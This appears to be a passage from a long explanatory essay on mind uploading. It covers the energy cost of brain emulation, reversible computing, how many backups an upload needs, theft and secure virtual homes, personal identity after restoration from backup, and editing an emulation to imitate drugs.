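An upload would use more energy than this, because the Fudan model leaves out so much. It has too few synapses, and their strengths don't change with learning. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* reports that ten times as many synapses would need about nine times as much hardware, which would raise energy use to nearly 3 billion joules per subjective second even if the speed stayed the same. The model also advances in steps of a millisecond. Compared with a run using much finer steps, its neurons' voltages were off by about 5% after one simulated second, and the error tends to grow in longer runs. That error was acceptable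 for matching brain scans taken every 0.8 seconds, but an upload would have to run for years.

The larger 2026 simulation on LineShine allows only a rough check, because nobody has published how much brain activity it simulated. LineShine draws 42.2 million watts on a standard test, according to the TOP500 list of supercomputers. The simulation used 81% of the nodes for about 2,900 seconds, so at the same power per node it consumed around 100 billion joules. To match a brain's efficiency, it would have had to simulate nearly 160 years of brain activity.

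### Why the estimates vary so much

Other estimates start from the number of operations a brain emulation needs. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that a computer with the capabilities of a human mind would need more than 10 trillion watts, about half of what humanity uses. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, calculated that this figure implies 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second if each operation uses 25 billionths of a joule, the average for the world's computers at the time. That is more than most estimates of what a brain does. More broadly, Sandberg objects that anyone can get whatever figure they like for energy use by choosing the number of operations first.

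The range in the 2008 roadmap supports this. The table below assumes 10¹² operations per joule, which Sharma estimates AI hardware achieves in practice in 2026.

| Level of detail | Operations per subjective second | Joules per subjective second | Multiple of a brain's 20 joules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 1,000 | 50 |
| Spiking point neurons | 10¹⁸ | 1 million | 50,000 |
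| Detailed electrical compartments | 10²² | 10 billion | 500 million |
| Compartments and cell metabolism | 10²⁵ | 10 trillion | 500 billion |

At human speed, only the coarsest model would use less than the average person's 2,500 watts. That model simulates whole populations of neurons, so it has no individual synapses in which to store someone's memories. The point-neuron model would use as much power as 400 people. These figures are optimistic, because brain simulations use their hardware less efficiently than AI programs do. The Fudan model has point neurons, and its estimated energy use is about 300 times the table's figure for a point-neuron model.

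### What could close the gap

Engineers have measured energy use more carefully on a smaller scale. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) compares a decade of work on the cortical circuit mentioned earlier, a standard model with roughly 100,000 neurons. The comparison uses energy per synaptic event (one spike arriving at one synapse), based on power measured at the wall socket. The last column of this table is calculated from the circuit's rate of about 960 million such events per simulated second.

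| Hardware | Year | Speed factor (k) | Microjoules per synaptic event | Joules per subjective second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster of ordinary processors | 2018 | 0.4 | 9.9 | 9,500 |
| SpiNNaker neuromorphic system | 2018 | 0.05 | 4.4 | 4,200 |
| SpiNNaker with better software | 2019 | 1 | 0.60 | 580 |
| One consumer GPU | 2023 | 3.7 | 0.074 | 71 |
| Cluster of 35 reconfigurable chips | 2023 | 20 | 0.048 | 46 |

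Energy use fell about 200-fold in five years, but the best machine in the table still uses more than twice as much energy to simulate this small piece of cortex as a person's entire brain uses. A real brain uses between 19 and 760 femtojoules (millionths of a billionth of a joule) per synaptic event, so the same piece of living cortex would need less than a thousandth of a joule per second.

From 2018 to 2019, better software cut SpiNNaker's energy per event by a factor of seven by dividing the neurons differently among the same chips. Simpler neuron models also save energy. Sandberg notes that one by the mathematician Eugene Izhikevich needs only about a hundredth as many operations as the classic equations for a neuron's membrane, and may still get the behaviour right. An upload's makers could use such shortcuts only if the shortcuts left the person's mind intact. A computer can sort a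 thousand numbers in microseconds, but an upload sorting them by thinking would need about an hour of brain activity, and its computer would use energy to simulate every spike.

Neuromorphic chips rely on event-driven computing, which saves energy by skipping computation for silent neurons. The chips also keep each neuron's data close to the circuits that use it. Even in a brain, though, silent neurons use energy. Sandberg cites an estimate that keeping neurons and their supporting cells charged at rest takes 38% of the brain's energy, compared with 13% for spikes.

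Intel says that Hala Point, its system of 1,152 Loihi 2 chips at Sandia, draws at most 2,600 watts. Holding 100 trillion synapses would take about 780 such systems, drawing up to 2 million watts. If they could run the whole network at human speed, each subjective second would use up to 2 million joules, 100,000 times what a brain uses. This would be a large improvement on the Fudan machine, but the estimate simply multiplies a maximum power rating, and nobody has connected so many of these systems.

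BrainScaleS, a German system, gives each neuron its own analogue circuit. It runs 10,000 times faster than a brain and uses 12 billionths of a joule per synaptic event, which is still 16,000 to 630,000 times as much as a brain uses. So far, it has done this only on a reduced version of the standard circuit.

Faster runs generally used less energy per event in the measurements that Senk and colleagues collected. A conventional machine draws fairly steady power while it works, so finishing in half the time takes about half the energy. Running an upload slowly on such hardware would therefore not reduce the energy its thoughts require. If the operator inserted waits between steps, the computer would keep drawing power during the waits, and each subjective second would use more energy.

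A point-neuron emulation that uses a million joules per subjective second would need to become 400 times more efficient to match the average person's energy use, and 50,000 times more efficient to match a brain's. Sandberg cites a historical trend in which the energy per operation halved every 1.57 years. At that pace, the first improvement would take about 14 years and the second about 25. The pace looks hard to keep up, because according to Sharma's figures, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2026 performs fewer low-precision operations per joule at its peak than the 2024 model. Faster memory and better connections between chips make up for some of this in real use.

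### The Landauer limit

Physics sets a minimum price for one part of computing. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit, so that nothing records whether it was 0 or 1, must release heat of at least

E = kᴮT ln 2

where kᴮ is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A 20-watt computer could therefore erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Sandberg gives a limit about twice as high, because the essay uses too small a value for the energy per bit.

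This budget is ample for simpler emulations but too small for very detailed ones. A point-neuron model running at 10¹⁸ operations a second could erase 7,000 bits per operation and stay within 20 watts. A model with detailed electrical compartments, running at 10²² operations a second, could erase less than one bit per operation. An ordinary processor erases many bits every time it multiplies two numbers, so no conventional computer at room temperature could run the detailed model on a brain's power, however good its chips became.

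Cooling the computer wouldn't save energy on Earth. Erasing a bit at 3 kelvin takes a hundredth as much energy as at 300 kelvin, but a refrigerator needs at least 99 times that energy to pump the heat back up to room temperature, so the total is no lower. A cold computer would save energy only where its surroundings are already cold, as in deep space.

The minimum energy use for a brain may be far lower than any of these operation counts suggest. A network of neurons loses information as it runs, because different earlier states can lead to nearly the same later one. Sandberg cites a study of a simple neuron model that put the loss at about one bit per neuron per spike. With 100 billion neurons firing once a second, that is 10¹¹ bits a second, and erasing them at room temperature would take 0.3 billionths of a watt. Sandberg calls this a very weak bound. It comes from one simplified model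 and does not show how to build a machine that erases only those bits.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that destroy information. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it destroys information because an output of 0 could have come from any of the other three input combinations. A Toffoli gate destroys no information because its inputs can be worked out from its outputs. It has three inputs and three outputs, passes the first two bits through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) notes that there is no fundamental lower bound on the energy such a gate must waste.

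Reversible computers would still waste some energy, and how much depends on their speed. A chip represents a 1 by charging a tiny capacitor. If C is its capacitance and V the voltage, a conventional circuit connects it abruptly to the power supply and loses ½CV² as heat in the wiring. An adiabatic circuit raises the voltage gradually and later returns most of the charge to the supply. When the ramp takes a time t that is long compared with the circuit's own response time, the loss is about

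E = (RC / t) × CV²

where R is the resistance of the wiring. Taking twice as long halves the loss. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a design tool for such circuits, likewise puts the trade between speed and energy at roughly one for one.

For an upload, this means that running at half speed would halve the energy used per subjective second. Power would fall to a quarter, because the machine would also simulate half as many subjective seconds per wall-clock second. Suppose a reversible computer running at human speed used the same power as a brain, 20 watts, and so 20 joules per subjective second. At k = 0.5, it would use 10 joules per subjective second and draw 5 watts. At k = 0.01, it would use 0.2 joules and draw 0.002 watts. At k = 1,000, it would use 20,000 joules and draw 20 million watts.

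Real transistors also leak a little current all the time, which puts a floor under the saving. If leakage takes L watts, it adds L/k joules to every subjective second, so the total in this example is

energy per subjective second = 20k + L/k

With 0.002 watts of leakage, the emulation uses the least energy, 0.4 joules, at a speed of k = 0.01. At a tenth of that speed, leakage raises energy use to 2 joules.

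A reversible emulation would also have to deal with the information that neurons lose. Keeping all of it would fill 12.5 gigabytes of memory every second, even at one bit per spike. Programs can run some calculations backwards to clear their intermediate results, but this takes extra steps and circuits. Erasing the surplus takes much more energy in practice than Landauer's limit. *RENESIS* explains that an adiabatic circuit can recover its charge only along a path that undoes the earlier computation. Without such a path, the circuit loses energy on the scale of an ordinary switching operation.

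Reversible hardware remains experimental. An American government advisory group recommended the approach in 1984, and since then about a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic test chips, according to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*. The main obstacle is the power supply. A reversible chip takes in as much energy as a conventional one, but saves energy by recovering and reusing what it takes in. The supply therefore has to store and return a large flow of energy billions of times a second, and it is unclear whether any device can do this. The paper proposes using the kinetic inductor, which stores energy in the motion of charge carriers.

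*RENESIS*, from August 2026, addresses the design problem with software that converts a conventional circuit into any of eight kinds of adiabatic circuit and calculates whether the energy recovered outweighs the overhead of the extra parts. According to the paper, it should work best for repetitive calculations that keep the hardware busy. Updating billions of neurons with the same equation fits that description well, but delivering occasional spikes to scattered synapses does not.

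### Endless thought on finite energy

In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson took the trade-off between speed and energy to its extreme by asking whether intelligent life could think forever in an expanding universe with only a finite store of energy. His scheme for doing this relies on the universe growing colder, because halving the temperature halves the minimum energy for a thought.

Suppose a mind uses half of its remaining energy in each period of activity. It uses half of the original store, then a quarter, then an eighth, and never runs out. If the temperature also halves from one period to the next, each thought takes half as much energy as before, so every period contains the same number of thoughts. Because the number of periods is unlimited, the total amount of thinking is too.

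In Dyson's model, a mind would have to think more slowly as it cooled. Its speed of thought is proportional to its temperature, so the heat it produces falls with the square of the temperature. But the heat it can radiate into space falls with the cube, so below some temperature it would produce heat faster than it could get rid of it. Dyson's solution was hibernation, in which the mind stops thinking while it cools, wakes for a while and then sleeps for longer. The gaps between periods of thought would become extremely long, but the mind's total subjective time would keep increasing.

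The discovery in 1998 that the universe's expansion is accelerating undermined the plan. If the acceleration continues, distant regions will recede beyond a horizon from which no signal can reach us. Theory predicts that this horizon gives off faint radiation, which would keep space from cooling below about 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. At that temperature, one joule would be enough for roughly 10⁵³ erasures, which is still a finite number. Krauss and the physicist Glenn Starkman concluded in 2000 that any civilisation's total conscious lifetime must be finite, and Dyson acknowledged that an accelerating universe changes everything.

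Hibernation also has a practical difficulty. The sleeper would need an alarm clock that stays reliable for longer and longer periods while using less and less energy.

Reversible computing breaks the link between temperature and the energy a thought requires, so a mind that never erased anything wouldn't need to wait for the universe to cool. But a finite store of energy and matter can hold only a finite memory, and a computer with a finite memory has only so many possible states. The mind would eventually return to an earlier state and, with no new input, repeat the same thoughts in the same order for as long as it ran.

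## Would backups protect an uploaded person from death?

If a fire destroyed the computer running an upload, an operator could load the latest backup onto another machine and start it. This would save the upload's life only if at least one usable backup survived and the mind started from it was the same person.

### How many copies are enough

Suppose an upload keeps n copies in different places, and each copy has a chance p of failing in any given year. If the failures are independent and the operator replaces failed copies at the end of each year, the upload loses everything only when all n copies fail in the same year:

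chance of total loss in a year = pⁿ

If three copies each have a 1% chance of failing, independently of one another, the chance of losing all three is one in a million. Replacing each failed copy within a week would lower it to about one in a billion, because all three would then have to fail within days of one another.

The risk is much higher if a single event could destroy every copy at once. If such a shared failure has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, the annual risk of losing all three copies, with yearly replacement, rises from 1 in a million to about 101 in a million. The shared failure accounts for 99% of that risk, so a fourth copy would lower the total by only 1%. Over a thousand years, the chance of total loss is 9.6% with the shared failure, compared with 0.1% if failures are purely independent. To do much better, the upload would have to make it less likely that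 one event could destroy all the copies, perhaps by keeping one on another continent with a different company.

### Surviving indefinitely

With a fixed number of copies, the chance of lasting t years is (1 − pⁿ)ᵗ, which shrinks towards zero as t grows. To have any chance of lasting forever, an upload needs more copies as it ages. If n(t) is the number of copies in year t, the chance of surviving every year is

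P = (1 − pⁿ⁽¹⁾) × (1 − pⁿ⁽²⁾) × (1 − pⁿ⁽³⁾) × …

For a small risk x, the natural logarithm of 1 − x is close to −x, so the logarithm of P is roughly minus the sum of all the yearly risks. P is above zero if that sum is finite and zero if it grows without limit. With a fixed number of copies, the risk is the same every year, pⁿ, so the sum grows without limit and P is zero.

Adding one copy a year is more than enough to give data a chance of surviving forever. If each copy has a probability p of failing in a year, the yearly risks of losing every copy are p, p², p³ and so on, which shrink quickly. In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) considers storage in which half of all copies fail each year. Data that started with one copy and gained another every year would still have a 28.9% chance of surviving forever.

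Growth can be far slower than that. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, prove that logarithmic growth can be enough, which means adding one copy each time the upload's age multiplies by some fixed number a. If n(t) = logₐ(t), the risk in year t is

pⁿ⁽ᵗ⁾ = 1 / tˢ, where s = ln(1/p) / ln(a)

The sum of these risks is finite only if s is greater than 1, which requires a to be less than 1/p. If p = 0.01, a must be less than 100.

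For example, an upload could keep three copies for its first nine years, four until year 99, five until year 999, and so on. The first period adds a risk of nine in a million, the second adds 0.9 in a million, and each later period adds a tenth as much as the one before. The chance of ever losing everything would be one in 100,000. In its billionth year, the upload would need only twelve copies. If it instead added a copy each time its age grew a hundredfold, each period would have a hundredth of the yearly risk but last a hundred times as long. Every period would add the same total risk, so the upload would eventually lose everything.

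This agrees with Sandberg and Armstrong's result, although their separate formula for the rate of copying seems to contain an error. It uses the share of copies that fail each year where it should use the share that survive. If 1% of copies fail each year (p = 0.01), the formula would require multiplying the number of copies by about 100 every year, when replacing the failed 1% is nearly enough.

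The plan can still work if copies share some risks. If half of an upload's copies always fail together and the rest fail independently, four copies are as safe as three fully independent ones. But no number of copies can protect an upload from a constant chance of losing them all at once, as both papers point out. If that chance is one in 10,000 a year, the upload has even odds of lasting about 6,900 years. To last indefinitely, it would have to keep reducing the shared risk too. If the risk started at one in 10,000 and fell with the square of time, to a quarter of that in the second year and a ninth in the third, the total risk over all time would be only about 1.6 in 10,000.

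Sandberg and Armstrong expect risks that affect many copies at once to matter most in practice. A large store of backups might attract terrorists, and the system that detects and replaces failed copies can also fail. They suggest running several such systems independently, with another system monitoring them. Eubanks compares survival through backups with evolution, in which a species survives because its members live in different places and in different ways. An upload can use only part of that strategy, because its backups all have to contain the same person. They can differ only in location, hardware, file format and owner.

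### The size of a snapshot

The size of a backup depends on how much detail the emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the 2008 roadmap's range of 5 × 10¹⁵ to 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits, or about 600 terabytes to more than a quadrillion terabytes. The roadmap estimates 8,000 terabytes for a network of spiking point neurons, at eight bytes for each of 10¹⁵ connections. The estimate rises to 10,000 terabytes when the neurons are divided into electrical compartments, and to a million terabytes when the cell's metabolism is included.

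An 8,000-terabyte snapshot would fill 400 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. If each drive had a 1% chance of failing in a year and the operator stored no spare data, the operator would have a 98% chance of losing part of the snapshot that year. The 1% risk per copy in the earlier example therefore assumes that each copy has its own protection against drive failures. Archives often use erasure codes, which spread extra data across the drives so that software can rebuild what a failed drive held.

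Sending the snapshot over a 100-gigabit-per-second link would take more than a week. If the mind kept running, the parts copied on the first day would not match the parts copied on the last. The operator would have to pause the mind or first make a quick copy on nearby machines. Later backups could be smaller, since they would need only what had changed.

An operator could recover an upload's experiences since its last backup by recording everything it sensed. After an accident, a computer could start from that backup and feed it the same inputs in the same order, as databases do with transaction logs. If the senses took in ten megabytes a second, a month's record would fill only 26 terabytes. The replay would reproduce the lost month only if the emulation always responded to the same inputs in exactly the same way. Parallel computers often add numbers in a slightly different order from one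 run to the next, which changes the rounding, and in a chaotic system like a brain even a rounding error can grow. The makers would have to design the software to prevent these differences between runs.

### How real backups fail

Organisations with far smaller files than these lose data surprisingly often. Li, Miller and Long (2012), in *Understanding Data Survivability in Archival Storage Systems*, mention NASA's missing tapes of the original Apollo 11 moonwalk footage and an accident at the backup company Carbonite that damaged the data of more than 7,500 customers. Their method starts by multiplying the chances that each separate copy fails, as in the example above, and then accounts for events that can hit several copies at once, such as malware, earthquakes, fires, wars and power surges. Good figures for such rare events are scarce. The calculated chance of survival also falls each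 time someone thinks of another threat, so an upload planning for centuries could not rely much on any exact number.

Untested backups are another weakness. Li and colleagues cite a survey in which about 34% of companies never tested whether they could restore data from tape. Of those that did test, 77% found failures. The figures are old and apply only to tape, but they suggest that a 1% risk estimate may be much too low for a backup that nobody has tried to restore.

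Storage can also corrupt data without reporting an error. An operator who doesn't know a copy has failed won't replace it, which gives the other copies more time to fail. In the three-copy example, checking once every ten years instead of every year makes losing all three copies to independent failures about 87 times as likely. Each copy has a 9.6% chance of failing during the decade, so all three fail in about one decade out of 1,100.

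Archives use checksums to detect silent corruption. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file, and it almost certainly changes if the file does. A matching checksum shows that the file hasn't changed since it was saved, but it can't show that the file was complete. In the toy network of three neurons, a snapshot that left out the record of C's firing would pass every check and still run differently from the original. If malware had altered the upload before the backup, the checksum would match the altered mind, so an operator should keep some older snapshots.

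The only way to fully test an upload's backup is to run it, which would mean waking a second person who might not want the operator to end the test. Running the backup also requires working emulation software and compatible hardware, which someone would have to maintain for as long as the backup was meant to last.

### The risk of theft

Extra backups make loss less likely, since the operator can replace a lost copy, but they make theft more likely, and a theft cannot be undone. If each copy has a chance s of being stolen in a year, independently of the others, the chance that thieves get at least one is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ for n copies, or roughly n × s when s is small. With s = 0.001, an upload with three copies faces a 0.3% risk of theft each year and a 95% risk over a thousand years.

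A thief could run thousands of copies of the person and torture them or force them to work. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that the wider danger also depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can control who uses their processors, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if computing time is easy to steal.

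*The Perils and the Promises of Mind Uploading*, from the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, suggests guarding against theft with strong encryption, a remote location-finder and a function that erases a stolen copy. Encryption is the most useful of these because a thief without the key could not read the data. The other two might never run if the thief copied the file and studied it on a disconnected machine.

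Encrypting the backups adds another shared point of failure, because losing the key would make every backup useless. The upload could divide the key among five trustees so that any three could recover it. No single trustee could then steal the mind, and losing one or two trustees would not prevent recovery.

### Secure homes for digital people

A running mind is harder to protect, because an ordinary computer has to decrypt the mind's state before updating it. In *Secure homes for digital people* (2021), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a way around this. Each upload would live in a virtual home where it controls its surroundings and sensations. Other people could run the home and send it messages, but couldn't read or edit the mind inside. The upload could decide how to receive the messages and could pause itself for as long as it liked.

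The design relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still works but hides its secrets, in this case a cryptographic key. At each step, the scrambled program checks a signature on the encrypted mind to make sure nobody has altered it. It then decrypts the mind, advances it by one step, and encrypts and signs the result. The unencrypted mind exists only inside the scrambled calculation, where the computer's owner can't read it.

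The trouble with obfuscation is that it would slow a program by something like ten billion times, by Christiano's estimate. A human-speed upload would then run at about the pace Hanson estimated for the slowest uploads, with centuries passing for each subjective second. A faster design would obfuscate only a small controller and run most of the computation under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data. Christiano guessed that this kind of encryption could eventually slow a program by only 100 to 1,000 times.

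Christiano would not be surprised if further advances reduced the overall slowdown to a factor of only two, but also considers a factor of ten or 10,000 plausible. At 10,000, a subjective day would take about 27 years. The extra computing would also use more energy. Christiano expects the method will probably remain too expensive for most digital people, and hopes they can feel secure for other reasons.

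Even a perfect home would not stop an attacker from rewinding the mind. The attacker could save a snapshot, try a billion different messages on it, and keep whichever run produced a password or a promise. Christiano proposes a small tamper-resistant chip that numbers and signs each input, never reusing a number. The home accepts an input only if it has the right number for that step, so nobody can rerun the same moment with a different message.

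Another version uses devices that each hold two secrets and reveal only one. Before each step, the home turns the new input into a string of 100 bits, and each bit determines which secret one of 100 devices must reveal. A different input would produce a different string, which would require secrets the devices can no longer reveal. Christiano also sketches a version that uses quantum computers. It would need some new ideas, but he gives it at least an 85% chance of working.

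These protections make backups harder to restore. A commenter on *Secure homes for digital people* points out that restoring a backup is a rewind, so the home would not run the backup on new inputs. The operator would first have to replay every signed input since the backup, and a hostile host might have deleted them. Trusted outsiders could be allowed to certify that the running mind is gone and authorize a restart. But an attacker could try to deceive or bribe them, so an upload would have to weigh the risk of dying against the risk of someone else running it.

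### Would the restored mind be the same person?

Suppose an upload called Ada makes a backup on 1 March. On 31 March a fire destroys her computer, along with any record of what she sensed that month. An operator starts the backup the next day. The mind that wakes has Ada's character and believes it is Ada. It remembers making the backup but nothing from the rest of March.

On the psychological view of identity, a person continues through links such as memories, intentions and character. The philosopher Derek Parfit developed a version of this view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined surgeons transplanting each half of a patient's brain into a different body. If only one transplant worked, the patient would survive. If both worked, there would be two people, and the patient couldn't be identical to both because they are not identical to each other. Parfit thought it absurd to say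 that the second success killed the patient. He concluded that psychological links matter more than identity, and that these links can hold to varying degrees.

By this standard, Ada loses a month of memories in the fire, along with whatever she learned or decided in that time, but nearly all her other links to the restored mind remain. Parfit discussed a sleeping pill that erases the memory of the last half hour before sleep. Someone in that half hour will never remember it, but needn't think of falling asleep as dying. Losing a month is worse, and losing ten years is worse still, but on Parfit's view there is no exact point at which forgetting becomes death.

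David Chalmers gave a reason for doubt in a 2010 paper on uploading. If a machine scanned someone's brain without harming it and started an upload, the person would still be there, so the upload would seem to be somebody else. Destroying the original brain would not change the upload, so it's hard to see how that could turn the upload into the original person. Likewise, if the operator had started Ada's backup on 15 March, she would have regarded it as another person, and a fire in her own computer would not have turned the backup into her.

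Chalmers also argued the other side, using the kind of gradual replacement with chips that he used to defend machine consciousness. If surgeons replaced 1% of the brain each month, the patient seems unlikely to die in any particular month, so the patient should survive the whole process. It is unclear why working faster would alone kill anyone. Chalmers considered gradual replacement the safest way to upload.

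Ada could apply this advice by running on two computers that make the same updates from the same inputs. If one was destroyed, the other would carry on without a gap or a missing month. This resembles gradual replacement more closely than restoring an old file does. She would still need ordinary backups, because malware or a faulty input could damage both running copies.

Michael Cerullo, who wrote about uploading in the journal *Minds and Machines*, concludes that a person's identity can branch, with each copy "maintaining a continuity of consciousness with the original", according to Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one*. One argument for branching is that it keeps survival from depending on distant events. If a person could survive only as long as no duplicate existed, a stranger on the other side of the world could end Ada's life by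 starting her backup.

On the branching view, Ada on 1 March has two futures, one that ends in the fire and another that begins when the operator starts the backup. The person who made the backup survives, but the branch that lived through March ends, and its experiences do not continue in the restored mind. Ada could reasonably expect on 1 March to survive whatever happened that month, but as the fire spread on 31 March, she could expect only that someone who shared her life up to 1 March would live on. On Parfit's approach, the same loss is close to amnesia. The two views therefore differ most over how much Ada should fear the fire once it has started.

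Susan Schneider, another philosopher, denies that copying a pattern of information is enough to preserve a person. She gives the example of Data, the android in *Star Trek*, who uploads his mind to a distant ship's computer just before enemies destroy him. Schneider argues that Data does not survive, because a program is abstract, like an equation, while a mind is a particular thing that exists in a place and has experiences. She adds that ordinary objects follow a continuous path through space, and transmitting a file does not move the original object along one. On this view, Ada dies in the fire, and the operator creates a new person with her memories.

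Schneider's view faces a particular problem with uploads, because data centres often move running programs from one machine to another. If such a move would kill an upload, Ada might die many times a day without anyone noticing. If it would not, Schneider needs to explain why Ada survives a move between machines but not being restored from a backup. The gap in time before the backup is restored can't be the whole explanation, unless pausing an upload also kills it.

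The biological view holds that human beings are animals and survive only as long as the animal does. The philosopher Eric Olson defends it by arguing that wherever a person is sitting, there is a living animal that has a brain and can think. If the person were something other than the animal, two thinkers would be sitting in the same chair. Many people reject the view because they believe that if surgeons moved their brain into another body, they would go with it and leave the rest of the animal behind.

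On the biological view, the fire makes no difference to the original Ada, because she had already died when technicians cut up her brain for scanning. No backup could bring her back. The view does not settle what the upload is or what it would take for the upload to survive. If the upload was conscious, its destruction could still be a serious loss, but it would not be the human Ada's death.

Asking the restored mind would not resolve the dispute, since it would claim to be Ada whichever view is right. In *Contrastive Underdetermination Resolution, with Application to Cryonics Revival*, Perry accepts that science can't settle whether a person survives through a copy, but argues that the rational choice is to believe that they do. Perry is writing for people interested in cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), who have an obvious reason to want this to be true.

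Someone who is unsure whether a restored backup would be them could sensibly make backups anyway, because saving a copy doesn't harm the running mind, although it does add a risk of theft. Taking more risks because the backups exist is harder to justify. Suppose Ada has a 1% chance each year of losing her computer and thinks there is a 50% chance that a restored backup would be her. With a reliable backup, her yearly chance of dying from such a loss falls to 0.5%. If the backup makes her feel safe enough to take ten times the risk, that chance rises to 5%.

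## Could damage be repaired and moods changed by editing?

An upload's state is a long list of numbers, and an operator could change any of them. The operator could restore the upload by replacing the whole list with an earlier snapshot, repair a particular fault without changing the rest of the mind, or alter something that isn't a fault, such as pain, tiredness or a person's usual mood.

An operator can restore an uploaded mind by loading a backup file, without knowing how the brain works. The mind loses whatever it learned after the backup was made (whether it is still the same person is disputed). Repairing or altering a mind by editing it usually requires knowing what the numbers in the file do.

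The toy network of three neurons shows why. Suppose an error changes the strength of the connection from B to C from 1 to 0. C stops firing and no longer inhibits A, so A fires every three steps instead of every five. An operator with an old copy of the network can compare the two, find the changed number and restore it. Without a copy, the operator sees only that A fires too often, and could respond by cutting A's outside input from 0.6 to 0.52. That restores the five-step rhythm exactly, but C stays silent. In an upload, a treatment could likewise remove a symptom without fixing the fault.

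Comparing files would also be much harder for a real brain. Learning changes synapses, so a year-old backup would differ from the running mind in a huge number of places, and most of the differences would be memories. If the damage was there before the scan, as with a stroke, or if the scan lost synapses, the operator would have no healthy version to compare and would have to work out what the missing tissue used to do.

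### Imitating a drug

A drug works by changing how particular molecules behave. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests producing the same effects by altering an emulation's software. Programmers would find out which receptors the drug acts on, identify the neurons that have them, and change the corresponding numbers in those neurons' equations.

Sedatives are a fairly simple case. Many of them act on receptors for GABA, the brain's main inhibitory chemical. When one neuron releases GABA onto another, the receptors open channels that hold down the second neuron's voltage, making that neuron less likely to fire. Diazepam (Valium) makes the channels open more often, and the anaesthetic propofol keeps them open for longer.

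In a model, the average strength of this inhibition is roughly

I = r × g × τ

where r is the number of inhibitory signals arriving per second, g is how far each one opens the channels, and τ is how long the channels take to close. If 400 signals arrive each second, g is 1 and τ is 10 milliseconds, then I is 4. The neuron's voltage settles at an average of the levels towards which its different channels pull it. Inhibitory channels and the neuron's natural leak both pull towards about −70 millivolts, while excitatory channels pull towards 0. With a leak of strength L and excitation of strength E, the result is

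V = −70 × (L + I) / (L + I + E)

If L is 10 and E is 6, V is −49 millivolts, so a neuron that fires at −50 would keep firing. To imitate propofol, the programmer doubles τ to 20 milliseconds. This raises I to 8 and lowers V to −52.5, so the neuron fires only when a chance burst of excitation pushes it over the threshold. Making the same change at every synapse with these receptors would quiet much of the brain.

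An edit that imitated diazepam could start at one time step and stop at another, whereas the body takes a day or more to clear half a dose of the drug. The edit could also be more selective than a pill. Around 2000, researchers at the University of Zurich bred mice with a small change to one version of the GABA receptor. Diazepam no longer sedated these mice, though it still reduced their anxiety. An operator who knew which neurons carried which version of the receptor could try to calm an upload without making it drowsy.

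A fast edit doesn't always produce a fast effect, though. Common antidepressants block the reabsorption of serotonin within hours, but patients usually wait weeks to feel better, probably because the brain has to adapt first. An upload would need those weeks too, in subjective time. Brains also adapt to diazepam, and someone who stops abruptly after long use can have severe anxiety or seizures. A faithful emulation would reproduce that adaptation, so switching off a long-running edit could cause withdrawal. An emulation that didn't adapt would no longer be a good guide to how the person's brain would respond.

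### Numbers the model doesn't have

Programmers can adjust only what the model contains. Zanichelli and colleagues report that most brain models still leave out neuromodulation, the process by which chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine change how whole groups of neurons respond. Many psychiatric drugs act on these systems. Researchers have very few recordings of neuromodulators across a living brain, so a model that includes them is hard to check.

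The scan is another obstacle, because a wiring map lacks receptor types and so might not distinguish the two kinds of GABA receptor in the Zurich experiment. Scanning methods that enlarge the tissue can preserve labels on chosen molecules, which could supply some of this information. Zanichelli and colleagues also list hormones and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, among the parts a model might need. Glia clear several chemical messengers out of synapses, so a model without them could imitate a drug's effects with the wrong strength or timing.

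A model of whole populations of neurons has no individual receptors to adjust, so the uploads that need the least computing would be the hardest to medicate. Adding the chemistry that most drugs act on would move the model towards the more detailed end of the 2008 roadmap's range, where it would need vastly more computing.

If Sandberg and Bostrom are right that engineers could copy a brain without understanding it, the first people to run an upload might not know how to improve its mood. The upload would be an excellent subject for studying this, since they could change one number at a time and watch what happened, but they would be experimenting on a person.

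### How precisely can anyone change a brain today?

Experiments on living brains give some idea of what such a search involves. In 2019, a Stanford team led by Karl Deisseroth made neurons in the visual cortex of mice sensitive to light. They trained the mice to respond to stripes at a particular angle, recorded which neurons were active when the mice saw them, and used light to make chosen neurons fire. Stimulating around 20 of the right neurons could make a mouse respond as though the stripes were there.

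This precision is impressive, but the researchers knew which cells to choose because they had observed those cells' activity in one of the best-understood parts of the brain. Nobody has a comparable list of the cells that make a person content.

Doctors who use brain stimulation to improve mood mostly have to search for what works in each patient. In 2021, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, reported treating one woman with severe depression. Over ten days, they stimulated different places in her brain and asked how she felt. They found a site where stimulation lifted her mood, and a pattern of activity elsewhere in her brain that accompanied her symptoms. They then implanted a device that delivered a six-second burst of stimulation to that site whenever it detected the pattern. Her depression went into remission within months. The study had no comparison group, and the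 same settings might do nothing for someone else.

The approach is more established for movement disorders. In February 2025, American regulators approved a brain stimulator for Parkinson's disease that adjusts its stimulation in response to a rhythm it detects in the patient's brain. Its electrode contacts are about 1.5 millimetres long, so each pulse affects thousands of neurons of many types.

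An operator could reach any neuron in an upload without surgery, which would remove the limit on precision. The operator would still have to work out which neurons to change. The doctors in San Francisco found their target through trial and error on the patient herself, and most proposals for editing uploads rely on trial and error with copies.

### Rested snapshots

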